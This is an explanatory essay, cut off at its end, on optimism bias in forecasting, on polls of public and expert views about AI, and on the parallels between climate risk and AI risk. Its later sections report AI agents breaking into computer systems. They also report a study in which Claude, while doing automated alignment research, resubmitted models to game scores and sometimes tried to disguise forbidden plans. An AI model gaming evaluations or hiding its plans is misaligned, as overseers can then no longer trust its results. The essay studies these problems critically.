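Watching a short video about optimism bias did not change how people weighed climate news, so telling forecasters to be less hopeful may not achieve much. Changing how they make forecasts is more promising.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school textbook. As he recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, everyone on the team guessed they would finish in about two years. He then asked a colleague who knew about school curricula how long similar teams had taken. About 40% had never finished, and the others had needed seven to ten years. The colleague had known this but hadn't used it in his own guess, and the book took another eight years.

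The team had taken what Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view, forecasting from the details of their own plan. The outside view starts with what happened to similar plans. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a method called reference-class forecasting. A forecaster collects similar finished projects, finds how far each missed its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly.

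For example, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, collected the costs of 355 railway projects. Half of them exceeded their estimates by no more than 19%, and 80% by no more than 60%. The government can use these figures to correct a new estimate without knowing whether past overruns came from optimism, dishonesty or bad luck. If engineers think that a new railway will cost £1 billion, the government should budget £1.19 billion for an even chance of having enough, or £1.6 billion for an 80% chance.

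Most comparisons favour reference class forecasting. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles in *Reference class forecasting* and described studies in which the method predicted costs better than conventional methods, including one of 420 building projects in Turkey. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate.

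Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that the average cost overrun then fell from 38% to 5%. British projects also beat their target for finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects, which did not use the method, missed theirs by 17%.

The fall from 38% to 5% is less impressive than it looks. The British government no longer had records of the earlier projects, so Park took the 38% from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald and couldn't check how similar the two groups of projects were. A larger budget also reduces the overrun without making construction cheaper. A project that costs £138 million overruns a £100 million budget by 38%, but a £131 million budget by only 5%. Taxpayers pay the same in both cases, though the larger budget gives them a better idea of the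 bill before they commit.

*The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* describes a Danish project costing 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives despite using the method. One failure doesn't refute a probabilistic method, since a budget with an 80% chance of being large enough should be too small one time in five. But the study also argues that the people and organisations involved can bias the new estimate, for instance when they choose which projects to compare.

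Researchers also disagree about whether optimism is the main cause of overruns. Some whose work Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed blame complexity and honest error, and point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Chapman reports that Swedish road and rail projects typically overran by only 2.7%, which suggests that large overruns aren't inevitable. A Swedish official who added 60% to every railway budget based on overruns elsewhere would probably set aside far too much.

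### A worked budget

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to deciding whether public spending is worthwhile, tells officials to raise their estimates of costs and delays and to lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of these changes on their own organisation's record of past errors. If they have no such record, they can use the Treasury's standard percentages.

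HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies this to an unusual civil engineering project that officials first estimate will cost £100 million. They add the standard adjustment of 66%, for a starting total of £166 million. Later, they identify a problem that would add £30 million, and they spend £10 million to prevent it.

| Stage | Expected cost | Allowance for optimism | Total |
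|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | £100m | None | £100m |
| After the standard adjustment | £100m | £66m | £166m |
| After preventing the £30m problem | £110m | £36m | £146m |

The last step may reintroduce some optimism. The example deducts the full £30 million without giving the chance that the problem would have occurred. If that chance was 50%, the problem accounted for only £15 million of the expected overrun, so the allowance should have fallen only to £51 million. Officials who want a project approved also have a reason to exaggerate how many problems they have prevented. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, the guidance that contains the percentages, therefore calls for independent checks before anyone reduces the allowance.

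The 66% is the average past overrun for such projects at an early stage of planning, so many will exceed it, although the guidance calls it an "upper bound". The figure is 24% for ordinary buildings and 200% for new equipment and software. These percentages come from the 2002 Mott MacDonald study, and the Treasury still used the 66% in its 2026 example. The study had too little data to recommend adjustments for benefits, which may matter more than construction cost for an untried climate technology.

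The adjustments can also change how people behave. Planners who know that the Treasury will add 66% may submit a lower first estimate, and managers with a generous budget may spend it all. To limit such spending, the 2026 rules usually keep the allowance out of the project's own budget.

### When there are no similar cases

Reference-class forecasting works best for things people have done many times. Oxford Global Projects says that 20 to 30 similar projects are enough to learn something useful, but it owns a large database of past projects and stands to benefit from the method's use. Even for railways, the recommended correction has changed a lot. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) used data from 46 railways and recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget. With data from 355 railways, the figure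 fell to 19%.

We can learn even less about rare disasters from twenty cases. If each project has a 14% chance of ending in catastrophe, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 20 will. We can also miss the danger by looking only at the typical result. Among the 5,303 computer projects in the same database, the median cost overrun was zero, but the average was 42% because some went badly wrong. *The Green Book* warns that the usual ranges often don't cover rare and extreme outcomes such as pandemics.

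Forecasters have no similar cases for the climate of 2100, but they can break the question into parts that have a track record. They can find out how often governments keep their emissions pledges, or how many of the carbon capture plants that companies announce are built. They then have to combine the answers, and a failure in one part can make failures in others more likely. If carbon capture fails, for instance, governments may find it harder to meet their pledges.

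Deciding which technologies count as similar is another problem. Someone who compares carbon removal machines with solar panels will expect them to become cheap, while someone who compares them with carbon capture plants will expect most of the plans to fail. An optimist can get the forecast she wants by choosing solar panels. It is safer to try both comparisons. If they lead to different decisions, the choice between them needs an argument about the technology itself, such as whether a factory can mass-produce the machines.

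People also tend to think that their own project is unlike any other, which Cantarelli and colleagues call uniqueness bias. This is a reason to be suspicious when a company says that past failures don't apply to it. Some things really are new, but the company should be able to say what is different and why that would change the result.

### Imagining failure and keeping score

A premortem needs no past cases. Before a team starts work, its leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly and to write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise partly because it makes criticism easier. Someone who might otherwise seem disloyal for doubting the plan can impress colleagues by spotting a flaw.

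In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people gave longer explanations for an event when they were told to treat it as certain. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists possible reasons. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins found in 2010 that this reduced people's confidence in a plan more than listing its advantages and disadvantages did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with, and neither result shows that plans succeed more often after a premortem. The exercise also can't reveal a danger that nobody on the team can imagine. Because vivid stories make events seem more likely, the team should use its list to find weaknesses in the plan, not to estimate the chance of failure.

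Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes if someone scores their forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Exaggeration worsens the average score in the long run. If events have a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% each time will average 0.21, while someone who says 90% will average 0.25.

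Oxford Global Projects describes a study by Chang and colleagues of 399 political forecasters, in which people trained to reason about probabilities made more accurate forecasts. Using base rates and comparable cases helped the most. The study is better evidence for training than for scoring forecasts, but the researchers needed scores to know that the training worked.

Scores are much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of bursting each year. One forecaster says 1% every year, and another says the dam can never burst. The dam has about a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years, and if it does, the second forecaster will have the better score. For slow dangers, the forecasters may die before anyone can score their forecasts. Researchers can ask about nearer events instead, such as how much carbon companies will capture in 2030, but someone who is good at those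 questions may not be good at forecasting the end of the century.

### Deciding in advance when to act

Even with a good forecast, people may argue about whether a 5% chance of disaster is high enough to act on. They can settle this beforehand by agreeing on a threshold. If a wall below one of the mountain slopes costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth building when the chance of collapse is above C/L. For example, a wall that costs £2 million and would prevent £50 million of damage is worth building if the chance is above 4%.

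The geologist's optimism affects whether the village should build the wall. If a careful geologist says "safe", the remaining chance is 2.6% and the village can do without it. The chance is 13.6% if the geologist is optimistic, and then the village should build.

The Treasury uses a similar calculation, called a switching value, to find out how wrong an estimate can be before a decision changes. In its example, a scheme with a £2 million initial cost remains worthwhile until that cost reaches £2.58 million. Officials can therefore make a decision without knowing the exact cost, as long as they can judge whether it is likely to rise by 29%.

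Some evidence suggests that acting on thresholds set in advance can help. In July 2020, flood forecasts for Bangladesh passed levels that the United Nations had chosen beforehand, and its agencies sent cash to families before the water peaked. Pople and colleagues found that these families were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar families who received nothing. The comparison shows that early cash helped, but not that the threshold did, since officials using their own judgement might have sent the money just as quickly.

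Thresholds fail when the people who set them can easily move them. The United States Congress has raised or suspended its limit on government debt dozens of times since 1960. AI developers have set thresholds for dangerous abilities in their models, and they face a similar temptation to move them when a model would be profitable. A threshold is harder to move if someone else measures the danger and the response is funded in advance, as the cash was in Bangladesh.

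A threshold can also be too simple. *The Green Book* tells officials not to reject a project just because its benefits are less than some fixed multiple of its costs, since some benefits have no price. When a danger is new, people may not know what to measure. Villagers could agree to leave when cracks in the slope reach a certain width, but if nobody has seen a slope of that kind collapse, they can't be sure that cracks will appear in time.

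## Are people optimistic about advanced AI?

Most Americans aren't optimistic about AI. More expect it to harm society than to benefit it, though they are less gloomy about what it will do to them personally. Specialists are far more hopeful, but many see a real chance that AI will kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless. Most of the polls are American and ask about AI in general, so they are better evidence of what people think about AI's effects on jobs and daily life than of what they think about losing control of very capable systems.

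### Other people's jobs

Most workers who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs aren't worried about losing their own. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 American adults, 70% thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that it might make their own obsolete. Among workers, 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar respondents also expected fewer opportunities, so retirees' pessimism doesn't explain the gap. A year earlier the two main figures were 56% and 21%, so people have become more pessimistic about both.

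Other pollsters have found similar gaps. Gallup (2026) asked Americans about jobs in general, and LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* (2026) reports a separate Gallup survey that asked workers about their own jobs. The polling firm Verasight also ran two surveys, described in *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) and *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026).

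| Pollster | Jobs in general | Own job |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 30% of workers are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete |
| Gallup | 79% expect fewer US jobs over the next decade | 18% of workers think technology is likely to eliminate their role within five years |
| Verasight | 68% expect widespread job losses within ten years | 23% of adults, or 32% of those who work, are concerned about AI taking their job in 2026 |

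These comparisons are imperfect because the questions differed in other ways. Quinnipiac asked people for a forecast about the country but asked how concerned they were about their own jobs, and someone who sees a 20% chance of losing their job may or may not say they are concerned. Gallup and Verasight asked about a shorter period for people's own jobs, which leaves less time to lose them.

Even matched questions could produce a big gap without anyone being wrong. Suppose AI eliminates 10 out of 100 jobs and everybody knows which ones. All 100 workers will correctly say there will be fewer jobs, and 90 will correctly say theirs is safe. To detect a bias, a pollster would have to ask workers for the percentage chance that they will lose their own job and the percentage of all jobs they expect to disappear. If the first figure were much lower on average, workers would be more optimistic about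 their own jobs than their forecasts for all jobs justify.

People's answers about their own jobs don't look obviously too hopeful. If the 18% of workers in the Gallup survey are right, almost one job in five will be gone by early 2031. Fewer job opportunities may also hurt job seekers more than people who already have work. A 58-year-old accountant can expect firms to stop hiring juniors and still expect to keep her own job until she retires. In the Quinnipiac poll, the youngest adults were the most likely to expect fewer opportunities, at 81%.

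Some people also have good reason to think they will do better than average. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the previous year's poll, 60% of people with household incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those with incomes below $50,000.

More people worry when the question includes their household. Konduparty (2026) reports in The American Bazaar that 53% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work. As in the example of the ten villages and the flood, the share may be higher partly because the question covers more chances of a loss, since a couple who both work have two jobs to worry about.

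### The same question about yourself and everyone else

Two polls used matching questions but found gaps of different sizes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults on whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll of voters on whether AI mostly hurts or helps.

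| Survey | Whom the question was about | Negative, or hurts | Positive, or helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Society | 40% | 16% |
| Pew, February 2026 | The respondent | 31% | 23% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | People's daily lives | 38% | 33% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | The respondent's own life | 30% | 26% |

In the Pew survey, people were less likely to expect harm for themselves than for society and more likely to expect a benefit, which looks like comparative optimism. In the Fox News poll, they were less likely to report either harm or help for themselves than for people in general. Harm led help by similar margins, 5 points for people in general and 4 points for the respondents themselves. Many voters may think that AI doesn't affect them much.

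The gap is similar to the one on climate change but less consistent. People rated their own climate risk lower than other people's in 81 of 83 comparisons. In both AI polls, more people also expected AI to harm them than to help them, so they were pessimistic about their own future too, though less so.

These percentages depend heavily on which answers a poll offers. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 31% in Pew's survey expected a negative impact on themselves. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between harm and good, but Pew also let them answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and 46% chose one of those two.

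Some evidence suggests that people do overlook AI's risks to themselves. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Oppenlaender and colleagues in which people knew that AI image generators might put others out of work, but overlooked risks to the users themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright. This is harder to defend as an accurate judgement than confidence about one's own job, because the legal risk falls on whoever uses the tool.

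### Will anyone keep AI under control?

People who think AI is dangerous can still feel at ease if they trust someone to deal with it, but most Americans seem to lack that trust. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about 60% weren't confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. CBS News also found that most Americans doubt government policy will ensure that AI is used appropriately.

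This is similar to the climate surveys, in which most Americans expected the world's countries to do too little. But none of these questions is about whether engineers will solve alignment in time. Someone who distrusts Congress and the AI companies might still expect researchers to find a technical solution, so her distrust doesn't imply that she expects a disaster.

### Specialists are more hopeful

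McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. They recruited the experts from people who had written papers for or spoken at 21 AI conferences.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
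| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| I am more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |

The experts weren't hopeful about everything. They were much more likely than the public to expect driverless trucks to replace drivers, and only about one in ten people in each group thought AI would be good for elections. Most people in both groups worried more about too little regulation than too much.

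Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology, but there are other possible reasons. People who find AI exciting are more likely to go into the field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists. Experts may also be hopeful because they can earn a good living from AI. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Experts at companies may be defending their employers, or they may know more about the precautions their employers take.

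Experts also disagree with each other, and their expertise doesn't easily explain why. In the same survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country.

### High hopes and serious fears

Asking whether AI will be good for the country is different from asking how likely it is to wipe people out. A researcher who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will cure diseases and make everyone richer, and a 10% chance that it will kill us all, could reasonably tell Pew that she expects a positive impact and still be terrified.

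Many researchers hold mixed views about advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

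Grace and colleagues also asked 1,321 of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

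A few very worried people can produce a gap like that between the median and the mean. If five researchers say 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. Quoting the mean instead of the median makes the same five researchers sound about three times as worried.

We can't tell from either figure whether researchers are too optimistic. There is no base rate for extinction by AI, so somebody would have to show that the evidence supports a higher or lower number than 5%. The question is also hard to answer consistently. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. If the wording can move a forecast by 69 years, it could easily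 change a 5% risk estimate too. The answers also date from 2023, and AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, according to its *FAQ*, so they may not reflect what researchers think now.

### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

People who know more about AI safety tend to be more worried, but this could be because worried people choose to study it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, mostly academics. The respondents rated how well they knew various ideas and how much they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

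One of the ideas was scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the participants who knew the idea fairly well or better, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

Only about 23% of the sample, or roughly 26 people, knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% is about four people. If everyone answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 9 to 43 percentage points. The gap probably isn't due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

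Some members of this group were probably professional AI safety researchers. Field recruited most of the safety researchers from a fellowship programme, and hardly any of them agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If eight of the 26 people in the group were safety researchers who all disagreed, then four of the other 18 (22%) agreed, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 19. The others might also have read about scalable oversight because they were already worried.

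An event at Harvard University suggests how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the event, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40–60%. The median AI researcher had said 5%. The questions were worded slightly differently, and AI had advanced for more than two years between them, but people who go to talks about AI risk are probably already much more worried than most.

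Field also tried to change people's minds by having them read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

This is weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference. Only 87 people finished the experiment, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Reading for five minutes is also very different from studying a subject for years. Field suggests that some experts dismiss the danger because they don't know the research. That may be true, but the survey can't show it.

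What people know about also matters. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to see its benefits. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned than people who said they knew hardly anything (50% compared with 31%). They were also more likely to be very excited (12% compared with 3%).

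A lottery would help separate the two explanations. If more students applied for a course on AI safety than it could take, the university could choose among them at random and survey all the applicants before and after the course. Those admitted and those turned away would be equally interested in the subject at the start, so any later difference in worry between them would probably come from the course.

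### Underestimating the speed of progress

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. When Grace and colleagues asked experts in 2022 when machines would outperform people at every task, they gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. In a survey a year later, that date had moved up to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Among the public, 51% of respondents to Quinnipiac's 2026 poll said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said it was developing more slowly.

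Individual forecasts also varied widely around the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey of the same panel about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI about an 81% chance or more of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it about 30% or less. Some experts may therefore have judged the speed of progress well even if the panel as a whole was too cautious.

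Even the panel's forecasts are easy to misread. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, discusses a correction to the panel's report, which now explains that the average expert expected 23% of panel members to say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid path. That isn't the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who was sure progress would be slow could still answer 23% if she thought about a quarter of her colleagues would call it rapid.

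An expert can misjudge how fast AI will advance without misjudging how dangerous it is. Suppose she expects AI to surpass human scientists in 2050, with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and it happens in 2031. She was badly wrong about the date, but this doesn't show that 20% was too low. She should raise her estimate if she was counting on another two decades of safety research, but she has no reason to change it if she thought the danger had little to do with timing.

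Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is often also disagree about how fast it will advance. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments from guests on a popular technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about human extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks the risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system for ever. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The arguments the guests made in public may not be the reasons they hold their views.

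Believing that AI is powerful is also different from expecting it to do good. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told participants that an AI had already predicted which of two options they would choose. More than 40% gave up a guaranteed dollar, as if the AI really could predict their choice. People who felt positive about AI were no more likely to do this than people who didn't. The experiments tested faith in AI's ability to predict a person's choices, so they are not evidence that people expect AI to turn out well.

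### Opinion before the break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of several incidents in which AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems. The best baseline for judging their effect on opinion is a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from 22–28 June, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years was 71%, up from 64% in 2024.

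The share who were more concerned than excited had hardly changed since 2023, when it was also 52%, so a rise to 60% after the incidents would stand out. But the steady average doesn't show changes that were already under way.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
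| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 8 points in each of the last two years, so another 8-point rise in a later survey might have nothing to do with the incidents. A similar rise among people aged 50–64 would be more striking, because their concern had been falling. Differences of 2 or 3 points in the overall figure could easily be due to chance.

The question about daily life could also miss a real change. Someone might be alarmed that AI agents can break into a company and still be happy to use a chatbot to plan a holiday. A better test would be to ask the same people the same direct question about loss of control before and after an incident. Pew could do this for future incidents if it started asking now, because its respondents belong to a standing panel.

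## Which lessons from climate change apply to AI risk?

Nobody can escape the dangers of climate change or advanced AI just by being careful, but a lesson from one may not apply to the other. The closest parallel is that people are counting on future technology to reduce both dangers. Many climate scenarios rely on future machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and some AI developers rely on future AI systems to help make their successors safe.

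### How the two risks differ

Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, show in a laboratory that it traps heat, and compare old predictions of warming with thermometer readings. Reviews of published research have found that well over 90% of climate scientists agree that people are causing the warming. Nobody can measure a future loss of control over AI in these ways, and AI researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment range from 0% to 100%.

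This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because climate scientists agree about the cause of something that is already happening. If we asked them how likely warming is to destroy civilisation, they would probably disagree too. Even so, people have much less evidence about AI, which makes it harder to justify confidence in either a good outcome or a disaster. Governments also find it harder to act without a consensus to cite.

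AI may also change much faster than the climate. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) likens climate change to a gradual arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. He likens a sudden arrival to 100 degrees of warming in a week. Nobody knows which kind of arrival to expect. Speed leaves less time to correct mistakes, but it also lets researchers test some AI safety methods within hours, while a climate modeller may wait decades to see whether a forecast was right.

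Almost everyone causes some emissions, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI. That should make an agreement easier, as it did when a few companies made most of the chemicals that destroy ozone. But a single dangerous AI system might cause a catastrophe. If one of a hundred equal countries ignores a climate agreement, the other ninety-nine still prevent 99% of the harm. If five AI companies each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their systems under control, there is only a 77% chance that all five will. With twenty companies, the chance falls to 36%.

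The number of AI companies may well grow. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that rivals can match the best models within months. They also see no physical bottleneck in AI development like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require.

Delay also affects the two risks differently. Climate change comes largely from existing activities such as burning coal and oil, so the companies that sell these fuels gain from every year without new rules. The danger from advanced AI comes from building something new, so building it later gives safety researchers more time. Waiting still does some harm, since a patient may die before AI helps find a cure. AI companies, like oil companies, gain from delayed regulation, but a catastrophe could kill their own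 staff.

In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that being in danger themselves can make developers less careful, because people tend to underestimate dangers to themselves. Developers may think that their own system is safer than other people's, or that it could hurt some people but never them. They may also stick with a design that is hard to align because they have put so much work into it. Critch cites research showing that software teams stick with failing projects, but he cites no measurements of how AI developers judge their own systems.

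Finally, some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Species lost to climate change don't come back, but countries can stop adding to the damage however much the planet has warmed. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if superintelligent AI threatens human survival, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. Ordinary faults in today's models are different, because developers can usually retrain or withdraw the model.

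### Expecting AI to align AI

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how AI might help align AI. Researchers would first confirm that one generation of AI systems isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. They would then use those systems to help align and test the next generation, and hand over more of the work with each new generation. The hope is that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, so the older systems can still help align and test it.

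The best evidence for this hope comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in smaller AI models. The faults included lying under pressure, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and helping with harmful requests.

Five copies of Claude worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, get a score and try again. The copies could build on each other's results. They weren't allowed to see the test questions or to have the small model imitate a stronger one.

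The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

For example, a model that gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards would score 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault by taking the geometric mean of the scores. A zero on any test made the combined score zero, so Claude couldn't make up for it by doing well on another.

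Claude found methods that reduced all ten faults without much loss of general ability. The methods also worked on a test that Claude had never been told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they improved the models' behaviour in conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke misbehaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* highlights what may be the widest gap, on deception, where Claude achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers achieved 20%.

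Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't improve them. Claude's result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 3 points, the luckiest would look about 8 points better than it was. But Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so making many attempts is a realistic way to use it.

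Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the plan of having each generation align the next. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet was trying to do well on, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

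People already know how to measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is harder to check, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The title of a blog post about the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out "well-characterized", so someone who reads only that title could expect too much.

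Some parts of alignment may therefore improve like solar panels and others like carbon capture plants. When an attempt takes half an hour and costs little, researchers can learn from hundreds of failures. But Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only after an AI system has been working for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive.

### Trusting the remedy before checking it

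If carbon removal fails, instruments detect the carbon dioxide that stays in the air, but people may not find out that an AI system made a subtle mistake in aligning its successor until the successor does serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

Their main reason is that people are bad at judging some of the research. For instance, it is hard to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well when it has real power. If developers train AI systems to do research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will be the ones people don't notice. Suppose an AI system tends to make 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can spot 90 of them. Training could remove all 90, and the work would then look perfect to the reviewers but still contain the other 10.

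More research may not help much either. If ten papers conclude that a new system is safe but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they are like the ten geologists who relied on one report. A flaw in the theory could make every paper wrong. Copies of a single AI model are especially likely to share mistakes.

Chen and colleagues' experiment offers some support to both sides. They detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score, though in eight cases Claude tried to disguise a forbidden plan. But the system that looked for cheating was also based on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots, and we don't know how much cheating it missed.

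Bowkis and colleagues present an argument but no experiment. Human researchers also make mistakes that nobody notices. There are good reasons to think an AI system's mistakes would be harder to find, but nobody has measured how much harder. Researchers could test this by giving AI systems research problems that people have solved but whose answers the systems haven't seen.

For now, it is reasonable to expect AI to help fix faults that people can measure, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on it to fix the others. Anderson and Peters took a similar view of carbon removal. They supported research into it but wanted governments to plan as if it would fail. Planning this way is harder with AI, because systems have to be quite capable before they are useful as alignment researchers, and developers who wait for their help may first have to build much of what makes AI dangerous.

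### Will there be chances to stop?

Some people are hopeful for a reason that requires no technical breakthrough. They think people will see a dangerous AI system coming and stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and set it out roughly as follows:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, several things would have to happen. People would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons, and fail to switch it off.
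2. Each of these gives people a chance to intervene.
3. Therefore, people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

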